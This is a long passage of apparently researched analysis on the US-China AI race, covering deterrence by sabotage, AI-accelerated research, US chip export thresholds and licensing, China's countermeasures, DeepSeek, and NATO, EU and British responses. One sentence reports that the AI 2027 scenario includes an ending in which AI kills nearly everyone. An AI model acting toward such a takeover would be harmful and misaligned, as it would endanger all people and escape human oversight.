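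The game shows how much such a belief matters. Suppose a state thinks that holding back alone means subjugation, so the payoff for doing so is −5 instead of 0, while the payoff for racing alone is still 2. The state now has to be more than 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, instead of 50%, even though the technology hasn't changed.

### From a Manhattan Project to deterrence

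In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress, went much further than NSCAI. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the commission's report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. NSCAI had wanted investment in many technologies, along with training, testing and some continued cooperation with China, whereas the new proposal concentrated on one technology and aimed to reach it first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the next day that the report contained hardly any evidence that China was racing to AGI.

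Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can be cautious, giving up some of that lead to make its systems safe. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the leader slows down, which will be hard for a government that has just told its public that survival depends on speed.

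The Manhattan Project is a poor financial comparison because it cost about $2 billion, or $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, and American AI companies already spend far more than that. A government programme would mainly add secrecy, first claim on electricity and chips, and state control over the result, which are also the features that would most alarm a rival.

Schmidt himself opposed the idea. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. Wang had recently told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. The three argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals would do nothing while the United States gained permanent power over them. They thought China would be more likely to steal the technology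 or attack the project, which would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage should deter any state from making a bid for dominance in AI. Rivals could respond first by spying and launching cyberattacks on the training of its models, and in the last resort by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction". It also recommends that governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and that the United States build more of its own chips and drones. Schmidt still supported competition, but by 2025 he wanted America to be strong in AI without making a sudden attempt to leave everyone else behind.

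In the game, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If success is worth 4 and a wrecked project is worth 0, a 25% chance of sabotage reduces the average to 3, which is no better than if both sides held back. At 50%, the average falls to 2, and each side does better by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

The plan has obvious weaknesses. A government has to notice the bid in time, and a better training method is much harder to spot from a satellite than a new data centre. It also has to be sure enough of what it sees to risk attacking a nuclear power. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI. Deterrence by sabotage would be least reliable in that period, because each side would have to guess how close the other was to AGI.

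### When AI does the research

By 2026 the argument for a decisive lead depended mostly on AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer's models can do much of the work of building better models, each improvement speeds up the next. A lead of a few months, which would mean little in most industries, might then be decisive. NSCAI's commissioners wrote in 2021 that advances in AI "build on themselves", but they did not claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

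Suppose one developer is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to make research ten times faster. Over the next seven months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old speed. The follower, still at the old speed, only reaches the point where the leader's research sped up. The lead has grown from seven months of ordinary progress to almost six years. If the follower's research then speeds up by just as much, it will still be only seven months behind on the calendar, but the leader will have had far more capable systems than anyone else during those seven months.

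The size of the effect depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and faster thinking does not produce more chips. If half of all research time is spent waiting and AI cannot shorten it, speeding up the other half tenfold makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. After seven months, the leader would be about 13 months of ordinary progress ahead, a useful but hardly decisive lead.

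The leader would also have to turn better models into power before the follower caught up. Seven months is too short to build new shipyards, retrain an army or reorganise an economy, so Ding's point about diffusion still applies to most forms of power. Cyberwarfare is the main exception, and it is probably where an early lead in AI would first prove decisive, if it ever does. As Scharre told Rodriguez, logistics slow physical warfare, but cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A model that could find serious weaknesses in a rival's networks would be useful on the day it was ready.

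The follower could also catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, or by training its own models on the leader's answers, as Chinese military researchers have already done with American models. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about this kind of runaway research, Chinese spies steal an American developer's best model. The scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation, and in one of its two endings the race leads to AI killing nearly everyone.

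The decisive-lead argument is therefore plausible but far from proved. It depends on a large speed-up, a leader that can keep its models secret, and a way to use them within months. It also makes compute more important, because a follower with the right methods but too few chips cannot run the same research at the same speed. For this reason, people who believe in a decisive lead tend to be among the firmest supporters of American limits on AI chip sales to China.

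## American limits on selling AI chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials cited military modernisation and surveillance, but the rules apply to almost every buyer in China, and Beijing treats them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. Washington has changed course several times. Since January 2026, American exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell China an Nvidia chip more than three times as powerful as the one they had to stop selling there in 2022.

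### Why chips became the point of pressure

AI chips come from a long supply chain with very few companies at each stage. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC's most advanced production lines print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American firms supply much of the design software and factory equipment.

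Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over chips made abroad if the maker used certain American software or tools. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ignored the rule could lose access to the equipment and spare parts that keep its factories running.

The supply of chips also limits how large a model a developer can train. The computing work available is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, minus the work lost while chips wait for each other. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about 57 days. On chips with a seventh of the speed, the same work would take more than a year, or more than 14,000 chips to finish in 57 days. Better methods can reduce the work needed, but rivals can copy them, which they can't do with chips.

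### What Washington said it wanted

The US began the restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. To justify the rule, the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also accused China of using AI to track its citizens without regard for basic human rights. Its evidence included China's stated intention, in the 2017 plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030.

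The bureau argued that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which goods were for military use. It therefore required a licence for any sale of a listed chip to China, and told its officials to refuse most applications by default. A ban on chips alone would have worked only until China could make its own, so the same rule also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

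Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to the private successor of the National Security Commission on AI, he said the United States used to be content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in important technologies, which was almost exactly what the commission had recommended for chips. Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also praised the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

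Keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces and keeping the largest possible lead require different rules. The military buyers in Chinese procurement records wanted small numbers of chips. One laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which a smuggler could carry in a few suitcases, so no embargo is likely to stop such purchases. An embargo can limit a country's total stock, which can run to hundreds of thousands of chips and matters for training frontier models and running them on a large scale. The 2022 rule is therefore much better suited to Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest lead than to the narrower military one. American officials would answer that a frontier model is itself a military asset, in which case the two aims largely overlap.

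### How the thresholds work

The bureau needed a test that would catch powerful AI chips and leave ordinary ones alone. It chose a simple measure:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the figures comparable. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying either figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,992. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for data in which many of the numbers are zero, but the bureau does not count those figures.

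Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it both had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included data exchange because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sharing results. If the links are slow, the processors spend more time waiting.

The A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was legal to sell, as was the H800, a version of the newer H100 with slower links. The H800's processing performance was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

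The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the condition on data exchange. The bureau also added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, the changes were meant to stop buyers from using many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. If a company cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but each would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be about 6. The 2023 rule requires a licence for a data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of 5.92 or more, so all three would need one.

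The table applies both rules to three Nvidia chips. Its density figures use chip areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H20.

| Chip | Processing performance | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Licence needed under 2022 rule? | Licence needed under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No, links too slow | Yes |
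| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No, too little processing | No |

The H20 came after the 2023 rule, and Nvidia clearly designed it to stay under the rule's limits. The bureau had created a lower tier of chips that exporters could sell to China only after giving notice, which gave officials 25 days to object. A chip fell into that tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score was 32 points too low for the first test, and its density was about 0.3 too low for the second.

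The H20 was poor for training but still good for running finished models. It had 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the standard H100, and could read it faster. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every new token, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. The 2023 thresholds did not measure how well a chip ran finished models. Running models became more important soon afterwards, when developers began to build "reasoning" models that write thousands of tokens before they answer.

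The bureau also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. When asked for more time before new rules took effect, it delayed most of the 2023 changes by 30 days but argued against a much longer wait. It wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about putting American firms at a disadvantage and was keeping the controls as narrow as it could.

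### From the H20 ban to licensed H200s

The policy changed direction repeatedly from 2025. In January the departing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the framework, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

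In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the administration reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

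Trump then went much further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 for processing performance and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau names, scores about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

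Sales to China must meet strict conditions. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment in the United States, and the buyer has to keep unauthorised users off the chips. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American order. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China first travel to America, where they incur a 25% import tariff. This lets the government collect money on the sales without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

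In 2022 the bureau said that keeping the A100 out of China was a matter of national security. In 2026 it allowed sales of a chip three times as powerful, again citing national security, this time on the grounds that American leadership in AI had security benefits. The two positions are partly consistent, because Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation of chips, Blackwell, which China still could not buy. But the United States had gone back to keeping a relative lead over China, the approach that Sullivan had rejected.

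In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

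In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with the report that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

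According to the same report, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This figure is harder to explain. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, and nearly all of them would have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in July. The 50% limit would also require at least 1.2 million H200s to have gone to American users. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the figure may be too high. If it is right, Beijing had become a bigger obstacle to Nvidia's sales than Washington.

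### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them. It can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet and bring home the finished model. The older rules dealt mainly with where the chips went, so this was a large gap.

The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. "Significant" means a combined processing performance of more than 12 million. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

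The limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 ordinary AI servers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined score of about 32 million, so a Chinese developer that rented the same machines today would be well over the limit. It could train the same model while staying just below the limit, but this would take about five months instead of two. V3 dates from 2024, however, and a frontier model now takes far more computing power.

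A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would work for running finished models but much less well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster warned that some of the government's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

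The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule's purpose as bringing remote use into line with the limits on physical shipments. It referred throughout to "super intelligence" chips, although they are the same AI chips as before. After a decade of American talk about a race, a Chinese official could easily read the new label as a change in Washington's aims, though it doesn't prove one.

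The rule could significantly affect Chinese developers. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of China's leading model developers, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented American chips. Moonshot has a reason to make the harm sound serious, since the government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. But the estimate suggests that these chips had become important to the company despite China's growing chip industry.

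### China's answer

The day after the 2022 rule took effect, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was describing American policy as a whole, but the chip controls were among the clearest examples.

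China's main response has been to build its own chips. Huawei is the leading designer, and the partly state-owned manufacturer SMIC makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In May 2024 the government created a third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion).

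Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and does about 1.7 times as much processing as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity. China can probably supply the extra power more easily than the United States could, but each system still requires 384 of the country's scarcest chips.

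Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to control it from outside. Officials then urged Chinese companies not to buy it. In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing's refusal to admit large numbers of H200s in 2026 follows the same policy. James reported that Chinese chips had already taken over the domestic market.

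These refusals deprive China of a lot of computing power. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong would equal that number, and each is faster than a 910C. If China has about a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that the Stanford survey counted, the H200s would increase its computing power by about a third. Beijing seems to think that securing its own supply is worth that loss, though companies short of computing power may well disagree.

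China also responded by restricting exports of minerals, where it holds a position similar to America's in chips. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of fast memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

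In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, a group of metals essential for strong magnets. The controls would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material, based on reasoning very close to that behind the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, Beijing suspended both these controls and the ban on the three metals for a year. By then it had shown that it could threaten American industry much as Washington had threatened Chinese industry.

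### What DeepSeek's release tested

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. DeepSeek also published the weights. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

Much of the shock came from a misunderstanding of DeepSeek's training costs. In its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded the price of buying the chips. Many news reports nevertheless compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies.

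Opponents of the controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. They argued that DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI, and that the restrictions seemed to have helped by forcing its engineers to be efficient. There is good evidence for the second claim. The H800 had slow links between chips, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. They also designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. American developers used similar designs without a shortage of chips, so scarcity was not the only motive.

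Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted stricter controls, argued that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that a cheaper model was to be expected by then because the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling everywhere. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips.

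R1 is a weaker test of the export controls than either side suggests. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and its parent company had bought around 10,000 A100s before the controls began. R1 therefore shows that the 2022 rule had a serious loophole, but very little about the 2023 rule, because Chinese developers were still using chips bought before it. Hardware controls work slowly because chips stay useful for years, and developers face a shortage only when they need the next generation.

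Later evidence fits the supporters' view better. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In December DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 technical report that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had less computing power for training. A developer has little reason to invent such an admission, though it is easier to blame a shortage of computing power than its own methods.

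### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale. For each American model that set a record on that scale, Epoch measures how long a Chinese model took to reach the same score. Since 2023 the average delay has been seven months, ranging from four to 14. R1 was four months behind the first version of o1, which is at the short end of that range.

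The gap looks different on other measures. Artificial Analysis's index put American models well ahead in September 2026, while the two countries were almost level on Arena in March. Converting a difference in points into months requires knowing when an American model first reached the Chinese score. All these estimates cover only released models, so the real gap is larger if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their stronger models.

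The estimates can also understate the gap. Developers can train for well-known tests, which makes a model look better than it is in daily use. Some Chinese developers have also trained their models on the answers of American ones. Training on those answers narrows the measured gap without showing that the developers could have made the same progress alone. A seven-month gap also matters more when progress is fast.

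The difference in chips is much larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated in December 2025 that the best American AI chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Based on the companies' published plans, he expected the ratio to reach 17 by 2027. Those plans could slip, and comparing single chips ignores Huawei's skill in linking them. Still, the figures clearly point to an American advantage, which is consistent with the large American lead in total compute.

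### Did the controls buy time?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek, the company most often cited as proof that the controls failed, has itself complained of a chip shortage, and Moonshot depends on chips abroad. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still can't buy the machines that TSMC uses. Smuggling has weakened the controls but hasn't made them ineffective. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is small compared with the millions of chips that American companies buy.

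It is much harder to say how much time the controls bought, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without them. American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, and some of that difference would exist under free trade. It seems plausible that the controls set Chinese models back a few months and Chinese chips several years, but no published method separates their effect from other causes. A delay of a few months matters more if AI speeds up its own development than if it brings power mainly through slow adoption.

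The strongest argument against the controls is that they encourage Chinese self-reliance. Beijing had wanted its own chips since well before 2022, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with software their engineers already knew. The government could pay Huawei to design chips but could not easily make private companies want them. The controls gave those companies a good reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips, because they could lose their American supplier at any moment. Each large customer then helps Huawei find faults and pay for its next design.

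Selling more chips would not necessarily reverse this. Lutnick's remark about addiction gave Beijing a reason to refuse the H20, and the repeated changes of policy made American promises less valuable. A Chinese manager who planned a data centre around the H20 in early 2025 would have seen Washington block sales of the chip in April and allow them in July, and then heard Chinese officials advise against buying it. By alternating between blocking and allowing sales, Washington lost some of the benefit of permanent controls, which would at least have kept chips out of China, and of steady sales, which might have kept Chinese customers loyal.

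The controls also made it easier for Chinese leaders to believe the worst about American intentions. Washington said the rules had a military purpose but applied them to hospitals and car makers as well as missile designers, and Sullivan said openly that he wanted the largest possible lead. Beijing can therefore reasonably read the policy as containment, though that is not the only reasonable reading. American officials had evidence that the PLA wanted American chips, and they had no reliable way to separate military buyers from civilian ones. China's spending on chips and its controls on minerals then gave Washington new reasons to suspect China, as expected in a security dilemma.

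## How NATO, the European Union and Britain have responded

Washington aimed its chip controls at China, but European governments worry first about Russia, which is fighting a war on their continent. Since 2025, many have also worried about depending on the United States. They cooperate with parts of American policy, but few European ministers describe beating China to the best AI model as their goal. The Dutch, for example, limit what ASML may sell to Chinese chipmakers.

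### NATO's two AI strategies

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. The day before the defence ministers' meeting, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg spoke of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The strategy's public summary is much milder, naming no country and warning only of malicious use by "state and non-state actors". Much of it concerns the allies' own conduct. They promised that their military AI would obey international law, that people would remain responsible for it, and that they would be able to understand its results. They also promised to test it for defined uses, to be able to switch it off if it behaved in unintended ways, and to reduce bias.

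NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous. In the new summary, NATO describes AI as becoming a general-purpose technology, plans shared testing, and warns that AI-enabled disinformation could affect elections or demoralise armies. It now calls its rivals "potential adversaries and strategic competitors", which most readers would take to mean Russia and China. The full text may be blunter, since NATO had released only a summary at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

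NATO's general declarations name Russia and China. Its *2022 Strategic Concept* calls Russia "the most significant and direct threat" to the allies. It also accuses China of trying to control key technologies and supply chains, as NTI's *Risky Business* notes. At the 2024 summit, the allies called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war, according to the House of Commons Library's *NATO's Washington summit*.

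NATO then stopped mentioning China in its summit declarations. Euromaidan Press' *NATO Summit with US participation recognises Russia as long-term threat* (2025) reports that the 2025 declaration left it out. The July 2026 declaration did too, which the Istanbul Policy Center (2026) called controversial. Length may be one reason, since the 2024 declaration had 38 paragraphs and the next two had five and six, but the 2026 declaration did mention Iran. NATO decides by consensus, so Washington also accepted the omission, which makes it poor evidence that Europeans overruled the Americans.

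### What Britain and the EU say, and what they pay for

The table compares NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) with two longer documents, the European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025) and the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025).

| | On Russia | On China | Measures that involve AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO declaration, July 2026 | A "long-term threat" | Not named | A shared "warfighting cloud" and "powerful AI models" |
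| EU white paper, March 2025 | A "fundamental threat" | A "key trading partner" that also seeks "primacy" | Up to €150 billion in loans for joint arms purchases; a technology plan that starts with AI and quantum |
| British review, June 2025 | An "immediate and pressing threat" | A "sophisticated and persistent challenge" | Over £1 billion for a digital targeting web; at least £400 million a year for innovation |

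These sums cover more than AI. The EU's €150 billion is in loans, which governments can spend on shells, air defence or moving troops as well as on AI. The Commission proposed stricter conditions for AI purchases than for ammunition because it wants Europe to control its most advanced weapons.

The British targeting web is closer to a pure AI project. If a drone over Estonia films a rocket launcher today, the pilot's unit may have no quick way to alert a ship or aircraft that could hit it. The web is supposed to connect them, with software that helps identify the launcher and suggests which weapon to use. Britain wants the web to work in 2027. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations, but the plan to fund them missed its autumn 2025 deadline, and the House of Lords Library reports recurring doubts about whether Britain can deliver fast enough.

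Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review said that forecasts for AGI were "uncertain but shortening" and expected profound effects on defence. It called for Britain to lead within NATO, mostly by getting new technology to soldiers sooner, but did not propose that Britain try to build AGI first.

NATO also spends its own money mainly on countering the Russian threat. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), the allies will invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones, and want five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups working on AI and other new technologies, has €1 billion in total. The allies have also promised to bring new products into service within 24 months. That is quick for a defence ministry, but software in Ukraine can become outdated in weeks.

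### Why Russia weighs more in Europe

Russian drones, but not Chinese ones, have entered Polish airspace. At the Ankara summit, NATO allies pledged €70 billion in military aid to Ukraine for 2026 and noted that European members and Canada now finance the vast majority of such aid.

American planners assess Russia from much farther away. The National Security Commission on AI did not treat it as a contender for the lead. In its January 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon called Russia a "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members and argued that Europe was rich enough to deal with it. Both views are reasonable, because Russia can damage a Lithuanian power station with a cheap drone even though it cannot challenge the United States for first place in AI.

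The war has also influenced which kind of AI Europeans want. The European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) begins with lessons from Ukraine, such as the value of cheap drones, software that engineers can change quickly, and start-ups that deliver in weeks. Europeans have founded more than 230 defence technology start-ups since the invasion, and private investment in defence and security start-ups passed €5 billion in 2024. Little of this work needs a frontier model, so Europe's slow purchasing is a much bigger problem for it than Europe's weakness in large models.

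### China as a supplier

The European Commission, like the United States, sees China as a rival for first place, and accuses it of seeking "primacy and in some cases supremacy" through trade, investment and technology. But most of the practical worries in the European texts concern trade. The Commission feared that a crisis over Taiwan could cut Europe off from materials and components. British reviewers expected their forces to face Chinese technology "wherever and with whomever" they fought, because China sells it widely.

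In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. The chips were simple and worth a few cents each, but carmakers soon warned that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention order in November.

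A country already behind both the United States and China has good reason to fear that a supplier might withhold technology or spy on it, and less reason to fear losing first place. European governments disagree even about the risk from suppliers. In 2025 it emerged that Spain had paid the Chinese company Huawei about €12 million for systems to store court-ordered wiretaps. Two senior Republicans in Congress then asked for a review of what American intelligence shared with Spain. Britain, by contrast, had already told its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

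### What the DeepSeek restrictions covered

These worries have led to legal action against the DeepSeek app in Europe. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had asked what data the app collected, on what legal basis, and where the data went. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient.

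In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it from their German stores. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company may send personal data abroad only if the data will have essentially the same protection there. The EU has never recognised China as offering that protection, so DeepSeek had to provide its own safeguards. Kamp found that it had not, partly because Chinese authorities have wide powers to obtain data from companies.

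Neither case concerned the model's quality, the Chinese military or the race for AI, and neither banned the model itself. If a firm in Munich downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers, its customers' questions don't go to China, so Kamp's objection no longer applies. The Czech government did act on security grounds when it barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's services in July 2025, but its cybersecurity agency made an exception for open models that run locally without contacting the company.

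European judges have applied the same principle to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to America in 2015 and again in 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. A third agreement has been in force since 2023. European privacy regulators therefore face the same problem with an ally as with China, though China is the harder case.

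### Dependence on the United States

Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* reports that Europe buys more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property from abroad, mainly from the United States. This looked like ordinary trade until 2025. That February, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. In March, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on Kyiv.

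Europeans also saw a warning in US policy on AI chips, which suggested that Washington might favor some allies over others. The Biden administration's chip framework of January 2025 would have let 18 allies and partners buy freely, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland and the Baltic states, the members most exposed to Russia, would have faced limits. The Trump administration later dropped the plan.

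In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a "tech sovereignty" package that includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Public authorities would have to check how much they rely on firms from outside the EU and choose a suitable level for each task, according to The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. For example, a town's swimming pool bookings could stay with an American company, while a ministry's most sensitive files might have to move. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) warned that favouring European firms could irritate Washington. European cloud companies complained that loopholes might let the large American providers carry on as before, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological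 sovereignty* (2026). Both laws still need approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

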